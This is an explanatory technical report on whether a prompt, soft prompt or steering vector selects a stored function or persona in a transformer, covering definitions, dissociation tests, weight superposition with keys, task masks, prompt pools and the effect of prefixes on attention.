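# Can a Context Select a Separate Function or Persona Inside a Transformer? Definitions and Evidence

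## What it means for a context to select a function inside a transformer

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on transformers. The same transformer, with its internal numbers unchanged, can answer a question like a patient teacher or a film villain, and can translate a sentence or summarise it, depending on the text that comes before the request. Researchers often say that the context selects a function, or a character, that the network already contains. This can mean several quite different things, from nearly trivial claims to strong claims about how the network is organised inside. Evidence for a weak claim is easily mistaken for evidence for a strong one.

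### How a transformer processes text

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding matrix converts each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers (80 in Llama 3 70B). A final matrix then turns the last vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To generate text, a program draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again.

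Each layer has two components, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions. For each token, an attention head scores the earlier tokens for relevance and brings in information from them in proportion to the scores. The MLP then works on one position at a time. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) likens attention heads to routers and describes the MLP as processing and enriching the information they deliver. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) gives the example of the words "Michael Jordan plays". Attention carries "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", MLP layers combine the two names and retrieve the associated sport, and attention carries the result to the last position, where the network predicts "basketball".

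Neither component overwrites the vector it reads. Each computes an update and adds it, so a running total flows from the first layer to the last at every token position. This running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it as follows, leaving out a rescaling step, with h_ℓ for the stream after layer ℓ:

h′_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1))

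h_ℓ = h′_ℓ + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Layers only add to the residual stream, so a vector that an experimenter adds at one layer remains available to all later layers.

The numbers in the matrices are the network's weights, and developers set them in stages. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token over an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Fine-tuning adjusts them further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which for an assistant are mostly dialogues with good replies.

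A prompt is text that comes before the model's reply and changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an early method for getting an assistant out of a model that had only been pretrained, in which developers put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's message. A soft prompt uses trained vectors instead of words. Engineers train a few vectors and place them before the input embeddings, keeping the weights frozen, and these vectors need not correspond to any words. Prefix-tuning does this at every layer, placing trained vectors before the input of each attention block. A steering vector takes up no position in the sequence, and an experimenter adds it to the residual stream while the model runs.

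### The model as a function of two arguments

Let x be the query, and let the context c be everything else the model is given: text, learned vectors placed before the query, or vectors added to the model's activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs). The model is a function f(c, x). Holding c fixed gives a function of the query alone, f_c(x) = f(c, x), called a sub-mapping in this report. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) uses the same letters more narrowly, with c for the instruction that requests a persona and x for a situation where the persona can appear.

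In a transformer, the sub-mapping f_c consists of the weights plus a fixed set of stored vectors. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so when the context comes before the query, the vectors computed for the context don't depend on the query. A program can therefore compute them once and store them. With a steering vector, f_c consists of the weights plus a constant.

Fixing one argument of any two-argument function gives a function of the other, so none of this shows that the network contains a collection of functions. For example, dividing 1 by a number gives its reciprocal, but a machine that divides need not contain a separate reciprocal unit or store a function for every number it could divide. Every prompt to a transformer selects a function in this sense, and no experiment could show otherwise. A claim about the network itself has to specify how much of c affects f_c,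 where the information that defines f_c is located, or which parts of the network compute f_c.

### Four claims, and what would confirm or refute them

**Dependence.** The weakest claim is that behaviour depends on context, meaning that f(c, x) differs from f(c′, x) for some contexts c and c′ and some query x. Because a model's text is sampled, two runs under the same context can also differ, so the difference between contexts has to be larger than that to confirm the claim. Matching behaviour refutes the claim only for the contexts, queries and measure that the experimenter tried.

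How much a persona appears to change a model's output depends on what is measured. In *LLMpedia* (2026), two models wrote encyclopaedia articles on the same subjects under different political personas. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in section headings between personas was only 0.02 to 0.06 on the main topics for GPT-5-mini. For Llama-3.3-70B it was 0.77 to 0.98, so the persona barely changed the outline. Yet the phrasing differed greatly in both models. Some of that difference would also appear between two articles written under the same persona, so the comparison should include repeated runs of each persona.

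**A compact key.** A stronger claim is that a key controls the behaviour, where a key is a compact code, independent of the query, that determines which sub-mapping is in force. In symbols, f(c, x) ≈ g(k(c), x), where k(c) is a short code that depends on the context alone, and the approximation holds over a broad range of queries. Without the word "compact" the claim would be empty, because the whole context is already a code that does not depend on the query. It is a large one, too. Beckmann and Butlin count the attention links behind a single prediction at the 101st token in Llama 3 70B: 8 heads in each of 80 layers, reaching back to 100 earlier positions, make 64,000 links, each with a signal of 128 numbers. On the key claim, one could discard nearly all of this, keep a label or a single vector, and still get the behaviour in question. (Engineers also use "query" and "key" for vectors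 inside an attention head. Those are unrelated to x and to k.)

An experimenter can test the claim by finding a code with one set of queries, freezing it, and applying it to other kinds of queries. The claim is confirmed if one code works across all of them, and fails if each query needs a new code or the code works only on queries very similar to those that produced it. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) uses this design. It contrasts responses that show much of a personality trait with responses that show little of it, in matched situations, to look for directions in activation space. It then adds those directions in separate, varied situations and checks whether they can both strengthen and weaken the trait while the responses stay coherent.

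A key that produces a behaviour may not be the one the network normally uses. Barez and colleagues make this point about refusal. Adding or removing a single direction can make a model more or less likely to refuse requests, but other, undiscovered structures in the network may also drive refusal. A successful key is therefore sufficient for the behaviour, but it doesn't show what happens inside the network when an ordinary prompt produces the same behaviour.

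**Selection.** The next claim is that the key *selects* a function, meaning that it picks out one the network already stores. A context *supplies* a function when the context itself contains the information that defines it. "Answer in French" selects, because three words are too few to define French. A list of fifty invented words, each paired with a random number drawn after training ended, supplies a function, because the weights cannot already contain those pairs. Many contexts do both. The list supplies the pairs, but it also selects the ability to look things up in a list, which the network already had.

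We can test for selection by comparing the information in the code with the information needed to specify the function. A code of b bits can distinguish at most 2^b alternatives. Suppose it would take L bits to write the function down for a reader without access to the weights. If the network performs the function on new queries when b is far below L, the code cannot have carried the function, and the rest must have come from the weights, which confirms selection. When b is as large as L, the test is inconclusive, because the code could have either selected the function or supplied it. The claim of selection fails if the weights could not hold the function, as with the random list, or if performance falls in step with the removal of the function's defining details from the context. The test's main weakness is that L is hard to establish. Nobody has an agreed figure for the length of "how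 to solve a word problem", so in practice the argument is safe only when L is vastly larger than b.

A very small update can improve how well a model uses abilities it already has. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained just 13 numbers, or 208 bits, which adjust the weights of the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct through fixed matrices. They tuned these numbers by rewarding correct answers to school mathematics problems, and the model then solved 91% of the test problems. Because 208 bits are too few to encode English, arithmetic and a method for word problems, nearly all of the competence was already in the model. How much the 13 numbers added is less clear. The paper's text puts the starting accuracy at 76%, but its table of results, which takes its baselines from earlier work, gives 88.2% for this model and 76.0% for a smaller one. On a set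 of competition problems, the same table shows a rise from 30.0% to 54.5% with an update of 13 numbers. What the numbers switched on is also unknown. It might be a way of reasoning, or just a habit of writing longer solutions.

When Morris and colleagues trained the same 13 numbers to imitate written solutions, without rewards, accuracy reached only 83%, so a failure to find a short code may reflect the search method. The 13 numbers change the weights, so they are not a context in the sense used here, but the same argument from size applies. That argument is harder to apply to soft prompts, which can hold far more than 208 bits.

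Watching the model before the intervention does not help much. As Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out, a latent capability and an absent one can look identical from outside. Their subject is fine-tuning, where the corresponding distinction is between eliciting a capability and teaching one, and they propose to measure how much usable information training writes into the weights. A model trains on n labelled examples in order. Just before it trains on each example, one records how many bits it would take to encode the correct label using the model's current predictions. From the total, one subtracts what n fresh examples would cost under the final model:

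EDL = Σ ℓ(θ_(i−1); x_i, y_i) − n · L_test(θ*)

Here ℓ is the loss on a label, θ_(i−1) the weights just before example i, θ* the final weights, and L_test the final model's average loss per new example. Random labels give a value near zero, because training on them doesn't help with new examples. A large improvement from little absorbed information would suggest elicitation. This kind of formula doesn't apply directly to contexts, because a prompt doesn't change the weights, but we can still ask how much of the function came from outside the model.

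**Separate parts.** The strongest claim is that separate parts of the network implement separate functions. The standard test is the double dissociation, which comes from the study of brain damage. Damage to part A harms only function A, and damage to part B harms only function B. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the textbook example, in which damage in Broca's area impairs speech production and damage in Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes two patients with reading problems. One could read every regular word and every made-up word but only 47% of irregular words. The other read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest made-up ones. Either patient alone would prove little, because the ability to read one kind of word might be more easily damaged than the ability to read the other.

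Even both patients together do not prove that the two tasks use separate parts. If the tasks draw on one shared resource in different ways, a patient with light damage may do better on task 1 than on task 2, and a patient with heavy damage better on task 2 than on task 1. Bullinaria explains that this case can be recognised because the lightly damaged patient outperforms the other on both tasks. A convincing result therefore needs damage to A to hurt function A more than damage to B does, and the reverse for function B.

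Other false positives are harder to screen out. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, trained a single small network to form English past tenses. The intact network got every regular and irregular verb right. With 80% of its connections missing from the start of training, it scored 75% on regular verbs and 22% on irregular ones. When 60% of the training targets lacked the regular ending, to imitate a hearing problem, it scored 38% on regular verbs and 97% on irregular ones. A single network thus produced a pattern that looks like two systems. The example is not quite a damage test, since both deficits were present throughout training and the hearing problem removed no part of the network. But McClelland and Lupyan also describe a 1995 experiment by Plaut in which the damage came after training. His network read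 abstract and concrete words through two sets of connections. Damage to one set hurt abstract words more and damage to the other hurt concrete words more, even though both sets served both kinds of word.

Chance can also produce a double dissociation. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* reports apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism and explains them as the tails of a bell curve. If a network is damaged in enough ways, some of the damage will happen to impair one function more than another. Bullinaria argues, however, that in networks large enough for no single unit to matter, damage normally yields only one-sided results, with regular items surviving better. He attributes the conflict with Plaut to terminology. But he also obtains a strong double dissociation between common irregular words and rare regular ones from damage spread across a network without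 modules.

A component can be necessary for only one of several behaviors without being dedicated to that behavior. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the chip of an early games console, which engineers understand completely, and removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games they tried. Some of the rest stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong, when removed. These transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that one game happened to need and the others did not.

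To confirm the claim, an experimenter must show that each function can be harmed without harming the other, compare the results with random damage of equal extent, and test enough other functions to detect any damaged part that many functions use. If a thorough search finds only damage that harms both functions together, the claim is refuted for that pair.

Large language models can come close to passing this test. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, it located the 0.1% of MLP neurons that mattered most, replaced their activations with values from a different version of the problem, and measured how much accuracy fell on all the other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points on tasks in the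 same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. The drop was larger within the same domain for all four domains, but the difference was much greater for language (20.4 points against less than 0.5) than for social reasoning (7.9 against 2.0).

This is good evidence that different kinds of problem depend on different neurons. It does not show that the context selects which neurons are used, because the problems differed. A grammar question may depend on grammar neurons whatever context precedes it. Showing that a context selects a function requires keeping the queries fixed while changing the context, and finding damage that harms f_c but spares f_c′ on those queries.

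### What counts as a persona

A persona is a set of traits, beliefs and habits of speech that appear together, as a character's would. Marks and colleagues trace personas to pretraining, where a network has to model the goals, dispositions and writing styles of the people in a story or forum thread to predict its next line. Beckmann and Butlin add that the profile must be stable and recognisable on different occasions. By their standard, many characters that a model can play for a few lines would not count as personas.

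A context selects a persona, rather than a single trait, when it changes several traits at once. *LLM Persona Unlearning* defines a persona as a consistent set of tendencies across responses, but its examples include agreeing with the user and expressing uncertainty, each of which is only one trait under the stricter definition. Suppose a prompt tells a model only to answer as a retired ship's captain. If the answers just use more nautical words, the prompt has changed the style. If the model also gives distances in nautical miles, is stern about lateness and warns about the weather when asked about a picnic, then traits the prompt never named have changed together, and the prompt has selected a persona. Scoring each trait over many unrelated questions would make this test exact.

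Style can also stay the same while content changes. The articles in *LLMpedia* placed different political figures at the centre depending on the persona, but the frequencies of function words such as "the" and "of" were almost the same across personas, with a similarity of 0.96 to 0.98. *LLMpedia* interprets this similarity as a sign of one underlying model identity. The encyclopaedia format may explain some of the similarity, since it gives a writer little freedom with such words.

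A task, unlike a persona, defines what counts as a correct output. Different personas can perform the same task, so the captain and a schoolteacher can both add 17 and 25. A vector that makes a model translate is therefore not evidence about personas, even if it meets the standard for selection. A prompt is also distinct from the persona it produces, since a differently worded prompt or a steering vector might produce the same persona.

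### The claims applied to four simple systems

In each of these systems the context is whatever sets the mode, and the query is the input that follows.

| System | Context | Dependence | Compact key | Selection | Separate parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = ax + b | values of a and b | yes | yes | no | no |
| Calculator with a degrees/radians switch | position of the switch | yes | yes | yes | no |
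| File holding two programs | a one-bit option | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Actor with two roles and one memory | name of the role | yes | yes | yes, if already learned | no, apart from role-specific lines |

The straight line has a perfect key, because two numbers, a and b, fix the output for every x. But those two numbers also fully specify the line, so the context supplies the function and the machinery only multiplies and adds. The example also shows how a damage test can mislead. Suppose we test the lines y = 5, where a is 0, and y = 2x, where b is 0. If the multiplier always returns zero, only y = 2x fails. If the adder ignores b, only y = 5 fails. This is a clean double dissociation, even though the formula has no separate part for either line. Testing a third line, y = 2x + 5, reveals the mistake, because it fails under either kind of damage.

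A calculator's switch between degrees and radians carries one bit, which cannot contain the sine function, so the switch must select a function already in the calculator. In degrees mode, the calculator converts the angle to radians and then runs the same sine routine that it uses in radians mode. Damage to the conversion step affects only degrees mode, while damage to the sine routine affects both modes. No damage affects only radians mode, so the dissociation is one-sided. A manufacturer could instead have built a complete sine circuit for each mode. That calculator would have separate parts but give the same answers, so behavioural tests alone could not distinguish the two designs.

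When people hear that a model "contains" several characters, they tend to picture something like a file that holds a chess program and a spelling checker, with a one-bit option that decides which one runs. The option is far too short to describe either program, and corrupting the bytes of one program leaves the other intact. Damaging the code that reads the option stops both, but two functions can share that code and still be separate.

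The actor is the closest of the four to a language model, and Marks and colleagues compare the model to an actor or an author. The name of a role is a short key that governs the actor's answers to any question from the audience. The name selects a role if the actor has already learned it. If the director instead describes a new character in full, the context supplies much of the character, and the audience may not notice any difference. The roles of king and beggar are mostly not separate, because the actor uses the same memory, voice and grammar for both, and damage to any of these would show in both. Only the lines are separate, since the actor could forget the king's and remember the beggar's, or the reverse. A claim that roles are separate therefore has to specify which components are separate and how much of each role depends on them. Beckmann and Butlin suspect that a language model's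 personas similarly share most of their circuitry and differ along a few directions, because a network of fixed size can represent more if it reuses its circuits.

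## Networks built to store several functions under different keys

One set of weights can hold many functions, each with its own short key, even if every function uses every weight. Engineers have built such networks, mostly to reduce catastrophic forgetting. A network that learns one task and then another usually gets much worse at the first, because the second task's training changes weights the first task relied on. With a separate key for each task, later training might leave the earlier functions nearly intact.

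### Adding weight matrices together

A layer of a neural network multiplies its input, a vector x, by a matrix of weights W. Suppose that K tasks each need a matrix of their own, W_1 to W_K. Adding these matrices into one would normally spoil them all, because nothing in the sum distinguishes one task's weights from another's. Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019), in *Superposition of many models into one*, got around this by first binding each matrix to a key. In the simplest version, the key is a random list of +1s and −1s with one entry per input, and binding multiplies each column of the matrix by the corresponding entry. If C_i is the matrix with key i on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the network stores only the sum:

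W = W_1 C_1 + W_2 C_2 + … + W_K C_K

To carry out task k, the network multiplies the input by key k, entry by entry, before it applies W. Since (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1, C_k cancels itself, and the output is

W C_k x = W_k x + Σ_(i≠k) W_i C_i C_k x

The first term is the right answer for task k. The sum after it is interference from the other functions.

A single weight shows why the interference stays small. Suppose function 1 has a weight of 0.5 where its key is −1, and function 2 has a weight of 0.2 where its key is +1. The stored number is −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3. Multiplying it by key 1 gives 0.3, the correct 0.5 with an error of −0.2. The error at each input is as likely to push the output up as down, so over a thousand inputs most of the error cancels.

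### How fast the interference grows

For one output of the layer, each function i is a list of N weights, w_i. The interference from function i is Σ_j w_ij b_j x_j, where b_j is the product of the two keys' entries at input j. Each b_j is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the interference has mean zero. Its variance is Σ_j w_ij² x_j², which is about ‖w_i‖²‖x‖²/N when no small group of inputs dominates. The keys are independent, so the variances from the K − 1 unwanted functions add.

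For comparison, the largest output function k could give is ‖w_k‖‖x‖, which happens when its weights point in exactly the same direction as the input. Call this a fully aligned signal. If all the functions have weights of similar overall size, then

typical interference ÷ fully aligned signal ≈ √((K − 1)/N)

With 10 stored functions and 1,000 inputs, this is √(9/1000), or about 9.5%.

| Stored functions | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
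|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 3.0% |
| 50 | 22.1% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 9.9% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 31.6% |

The number of inputs has to grow in proportion to the number of unwanted functions to keep interference constant. Storing 100 functions with 9.5% interference takes 11,000 inputs.

These percentages understate the interference, because real inputs are rarely fully aligned with the weights. If the cosine of the angle between weights and input is 0.3, the signal is 30% of its maximum, and the same interference amounts to 32% of the signal. If the weights are unrelated to the input, nine unwanted functions produce about three times as much output as the wanted one. Such interference is unavoidable, because 1,000 stored numbers cannot hold 10,000 arbitrary ones. The method assumes that each function only has to be right on a restricted set of inputs. Cheung and colleagues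 argue that this assumption is mild, because natural images and speech occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs.

The formula also covers only one layer. In a deep network, every layer has its own keys, and errors from one layer enter the next. *Circuits in Superposition*, a post from Apollo Research, described a related scheme for packing many small networks into a large one. Its sequel, *Circuits in Superposition 2*, reports that the first post miscalculated the errors, which grow too much over several layers, and offers a corrected construction. *Rotations in Superposition* tested that construction with hand-written weights. It worked in some conditions, but networks small enough for a laptop left little room for superposition.

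### Trained networks with keys

Cheung and colleagues trained the network with the keys in place, so training on a new task could correct for interference from functions already in the sum, but not from functions added later. Their main test used images of handwritten digits. For each task, they drew a random key and shuffled the pixels of every image into the same new random order. They trained the network on 50 such tasks in sequence, with 1,000 batches of images for each. Afterwards, its average accuracy on the ten most recent tasks was 97.6%, compared with 61.8% for a standard network without keys. Two earlier methods for reducing forgetting had scored 97.0% and 97.2%.

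A network is least likely to have forgotten the ten most recent tasks, so accuracy on the first task is a better test of forgetting. With 2,048 units in each hidden layer, accuracy on the first task hardly changed during training on the other 49. Smaller networks forgot more, as the formula predicts. In another experiment, the images rotated slowly, and Cheung and colleagues compared 10 keys per full turn with 1,000. The version with 1,000 keys did worse, perhaps because there was more interference or because each function had much less data to learn from.

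They also trained a larger network, ResNet-18, to recognise ten kinds of object in photographs, then four more sets of ten. Its accuracy on the first set barely fell. In all these experiments, they gave the network the right key. They left open how a network might find the key itself and how many functions a given network can hold.

The same method works on transformers. In *RanDeS*, Zhou, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) took many fine-tuned copies of one model and subtracted the original weights from each. They used random keys to flip the signs of columns and shuffle layers of the same type within each set of differences, then added the sets together. To run a task, a program uses that task's key to reverse these changes in the sum, then adds the result to the original weights. For 20 versions of an image model, average accuracy was 93.5%, compared with 94.2% for the separate models, and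 storage fell from 25.84 gigabytes to 2.87. Adding the differences without keys gave 73.8%. With eight versions of the language model Flan-T5-base, the combined store matched the separate models at 86.4%.

The keys almost certainly select stored functions. They are random, so they contain no information about the tasks, and a short random seed is enough to regenerate a key. Everything that defines a function must therefore be in the stored weights.

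However, the functions do not occupy separate weights. Setting one stored weight to zero changes the corresponding weight in every function by the same amount, so no weight belongs to task 3 alone. An engineer with a copy of task 3's bound matrix can still remove the task by subtracting that matrix from the sum, which also slightly reduces the interference in the other tasks. Zhou and colleagues present this as a practical advantage because they can add or remove models without recomputing the rest. A damage test that deletes individual weights or neurons could therefore miss functions that are separate components of a sum.

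Conversely, weight changes that look separate need not have separate effects. In *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models*, Watanabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) added together seven weight updates without any keys, each of which adapted a different pretrained image model to the same task. With this sum applied to every model, average accuracy over eight tasks was 90.06%, against 90.34% when each model used only its own update. When they left a model's own update out of the sum, accuracy dropped to 59.91%, almost exactly the level of the unadapted models. Each model's accuracy apparently depends on its own update and is little affected by the others.

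The updates were nearly at right angles to one another, but this alone may not explain the result. Watanabe and colleagues also trained a single update for all seven models at once, and it reached 89.34%, so a model can respond to an update that is not specific to it. A follow-up, *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (2026), also notes that right angles between weight updates do not by themselves imply little effect on predictions. In both papers, each model's pretrained weights do the selecting, rather than a context.

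### A mask for each task

*Supermasks in Superposition* (Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) instead keeps a network's random initial weights fixed and changes which of them are used for each task. Each task has its own binary mask, with a 1 for every weight to keep and a 0 for every weight to drop. Training adjusts a score for each weight, and the scores determine the mask. For input x and task i, the network computes f(x, W ⊙ M_i), where W is the fixed weights, M_i is the task's mask and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Learning a new task changes neither the weights nor the old masks, so it can't cause forgetting as long as the masks are kept.

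The masked network had to tell apart ten kinds of object in each of 100 tasks made from the ImageNet photograph collection. When told which task it was doing, it averaged 89.58% accuracy, compared with 92.55% for separate full networks trained on each task. The masks took up 195 megabytes, while the separate networks took up more than 10,000.

By the test of information, the masks supply the functions and hold everything learned in training, although the random network arguably contained all 100 functions from the start, as subnetworks. A random network has an enormous number of subnetworks, and the mask that singles out a useful one takes up nearly 2 megabytes, or about 16 million bits. The key is the task's number, and 7 bits are enough to pick one of 100 stored masks.

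If the masks count as part of the network, each task has a separate part, because deleting a mask removes only one task. But the masks can overlap, so tasks may share weights, and damage to a single weight may affect many tasks.

Wortsman and colleagues also had the network infer the task from the image. It blends all k masks in equal shares, processes the image with the blend, and measures the entropy of the output, meaning how uncertain the prediction is. It then calculates which mask would reduce the entropy fastest if its share increased, and uses that mask. The method relies on the right mask giving a confident answer, so it fails when a wrong mask does too. Wortsman and colleagues found this to be a problem on harder tasks. The method also has no key in the strict sense of a code independent of the query, because the image determines the function.

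More recent work trains the shared weights instead of leaving them random. *Continual Learning of Achieving Forgetting-free and Positive Knowledge Transfer* (2026) trains them together with a mask for each task, and adds a detector for similar tasks so that learning one can improve performance on another. What the network learns for a task is then divided between the mask and the weights, which makes it harder to tell whether the mask selects a function already stored in the weights or supplies the function itself.

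### A pool of learned prompts

In *Learning to Prompt for Continual Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) kept a pretrained vision transformer frozen and stored information about new tasks in trained soft prompts. Their usual pool held ten prompts of five vectors each. Each prompt also had a separate trained vector, called its key.

An image passes through the frozen model twice. The first pass summarises its content as a single vector. The system then picks the five of its ten keys that are closest in angle to this vector. It places the prompts paired with those keys before the image's embeddings and runs the model again. A classifier predicts the answer from the outputs at the prompt positions. Training adjusts the prompts and the classifier to improve the answer, and moves the chosen keys closer to the image's vector.

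On a benchmark that introduces 100 kinds of object in successive groups, this method reached 83.83% accuracy without storing any old images, compared with 90.85% for ordinary training on all the groups at once. Wang and colleagues list supermasks at 28.34% when the network isn't told which task it is doing, but that result used a weaker base network with an upper bound of 80.41%.

Early evidence was mixed on whether each prompt stores a separate skill that its key selects. On five very different image collections, distinct tasks tended to use distinct prompts, and replacing each prompt's learned key with the average of that prompt's own vectors cut accuracy from 81.14% to 58.33%. On the 100-object benchmark, however, the tasks shared nearly all of the prompts.

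Later tests gave less support to the idea. In *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?*, Park, Lee and Lee (2026) trained a similar system on the same 100 kinds of object, but in a stream without clear boundaries between tasks. The system scored 82.12% when it chose prompts by their keys, 81.85% when it chose them at random, and 82.38% when a single prompt replaced the pool. These differences are much smaller than the variation between training runs. Park and colleagues also examined DualPrompt, which assigns one prompt to each task during training. At test time, it chose the right prompt less than half the time. That is well above chance with ten prompts to choose from, but poor for a system meant to retrieve the right one.

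*Multiple Queries with Multiple Keys* (2025) tries to improve how inputs are matched to keys. It gives each task one key per class of object, and it processes the image separately with each task's prompt before comparing. That may well help when tasks differ a lot. But the result with random choice shows that a designed network can use keys on every input and perform well even when the keys contribute almost nothing. Scrambling the keys would test whether they matter. If they do, performance should fall, as it did when Zhou and colleagues left the keys out.

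### Keys that label inputs

Binding and unbinding can also appear in a network that has only one function. Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2023), in *MIMONets*, wanted to process several inputs for the price of one. They bind each input to its own random key and add the results:

s = a_1 ⊙ x_1 + a_2 ⊙ x_2

The sum goes through the network once, and a second set of keys then extracts approximations of both f(x_1) and f(x_2). Because the layers are not linear, they could easily mix up the inputs, so training encourages each layer to preserve the angles between vectors. On a set of photographs with 100 classes, accuracy was 82.30% with two images at a time and 78.44% with four, compared with 81.62% for a standard network that takes one. A transformer version lost 1.07 percentage points on average with two inputs and 3.43 with four.

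Menet and colleagues' network uses nearly the same algebra as Cheung and colleagues' networks, but its keys keep inputs apart. If the same photograph is fed in under a different key, a network that stores several functions should give a different answer, because the new key selects a different function, while Menet and colleagues' network should give the same answer through a different channel. *Superposed Latent Autoencoder* (2026) uses random keys in a similar way, to keep several pieces of data apart in one memory. Finding key-like vectors inside a model is therefore not enough to show that it stores several functions, because the vectors may only distinguish one item from another.

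### From designed networks to pretrained ones

All of this proves that a network can store many functions and bring one into force with a short key, and that it can do so without giving each function its own weights. It does not show that ordinary pretraining produces such a network. In the designs above, engineers decided what the tasks were and set up the keys, masks or prompts. Nobody tells a language model in pretraining where one task ends and another begins, and no part of the procedure binds weights to keys. (Mixture-of-experts models do have a built-in router that sends each token to a few of many MLPs, but that too is a designer's choice.)

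The mechanism also differs. A sign key multiplies the input, which effectively changes the layer's matrix. A steering vector v is added to the input. Since W(x + v) = Wx + Wv, it shifts a linear layer's output by the same amount, Wv, for every query and leaves the function otherwise unchanged. To switch between functions, an added vector has to act through the nonlinear parts of the network, for instance by turning some neurons on and others off. A transformer might learn to do this, or it might equally learn one general function that treats the context as further information about the query. Zhou and colleagues did start from ordinary pretrained transformers, but they added the superposition themselves after training had finished.

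## How a learned prefix acts on attention, and when it picks out a trained skill

Trained prefixes make it simple to look for selection in an ordinary transformer because the weights are frozen, so any change in behaviour comes from the prefix. A few lines of algebra also give the prefix's exact effect on a single attention head.

### Where the methods came from

Li and Liang (2021) noted in *Prefix-Tuning* that a language model is much more likely to write "Obama" after "Barack", and they wondered whether some context could get a model to perform a whole task in the same way. Written instructions failed with GPT-2 and BART, so they trained the context instead, using vectors at every layer and usually about ten positions. The trained prefix had about 0.1% as many parameters as the model. With it, GPT-2 turned tables of facts into sentences about as well as a fully fine-tuned copy did. BART's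 summaries of news articles were somewhat worse, scoring 35.05 for overlap with human-written summaries, against 37.25 with full fine-tuning. Li and Liang suggested keeping one shared model and a small prefix for each task or user.

In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) simplified this to soft prompts, which sit only at the input layer. They tested T5 models of several sizes on eight language-understanding tasks. Soft prompts did worse than full fine-tuning on small models, but the gap shrank as the models grew and was gone at 11 billion parameters. At that size, even a single vector gave strong results. They suggested that larger models need less of a signal to produce a given behaviour, which would fit selection. But one such vector has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each, which is too many for the argument from size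 to establish that the prompt selects a trained skill.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) point out in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that every text prompt has an equivalent soft prompt, which consists of the embeddings of its words. Every soft prompt has an equivalent prefix, which consists of the vectors the model would compute at those positions. The reverse does not hold. So if no prefix can make a model do something, no soft prompt or text prompt can either, including a written description of a persona placed before the query.

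### The effect on one attention head

For the token at position i, an attention head gives each position j a score s_ij and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_r exp(s_ir)

The head's output is the weighted sum t_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j, where v_j is the vector it reads from position j.

Now put one trained vector in front, at position 0. It has its own score, s_i0, and its own value vector, v_0. Within this layer, the scores between content tokens stay as they were, and the only change to their weights is that the denominator gains the term exp(s_i0). If λ_i is the share of attention that goes to the prefix, then

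a′_ij = (1 − λ_i) a_ij

t′_i = (1 − λ_i) t_i + λ_i v_0

Suppose two content tokens have scores whose exponentials are 6 and 4, so their attention weights are 0.6 and 0.4. Adding a prefix vector whose score has an exponential of 2.5 raises the total to 12.5. The prefix takes 0.2 of the attention, which leaves 0.48 and 0.32 for the content tokens. The first token still gets 1.5 times as much attention as the second. If the content values are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the output without the prefix is (0.6, 0.4). With a prefix value of v_0 = (3, −1), the output becomes 0.8 × (0.6, 0.4) + 0.2 × (3, −1) = (1.08, 0.12).

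The prefix therefore cannot make this head give more attention to the second token than to the first. It can only shrink the head's usual output and move it towards v_0, which is the same for every query. The size of this shift depends on the query, because λ_i depends on the token at position i. When λ_i is close to 1, the head outputs nearly v_0 regardless of the text, so a prefix can effectively switch a head off. Fine-tuning, by contrast, can change the matrices that produce the scores, and so change which token gets more attention.

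He, Zhou and colleagues (2021) had already given this formula in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, which describes prefix-tuning as a blend of a head's original output and a new term. Petrov and colleagues worked out what the formula implies for the tasks a prefix can teach. They also checked it on the language model LLaMA by placing a one-vector prefix before the first layer's input. After they rescaled the attention on the content to add up to 1, one head's attention pattern was the same with and without the prefix. The head's outputs also matched the formula.

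With several prefix vectors, the fixed v_0 becomes a weighted average of their values, and the weights can vary from token to token, so the prefix has more freedom than the word "bias" suggests. In *ReasonCACHE*, Gupta, Isola and colleagues (2026) construct a bare attention layer whose input tokens all lie along one line and belong to two classes. The layer must output one vector for the first class and a perpendicular vector for the second. Two prefix vectors make this possible because each class of token can attend to a different one, whereas changing the layer's own matrices cannot, because every output would still lie along a single line. Petrov and colleagues' claim that full fine-tuning is strictly more powerful than prefix-tuning therefore does not hold for every isolated attention layer.

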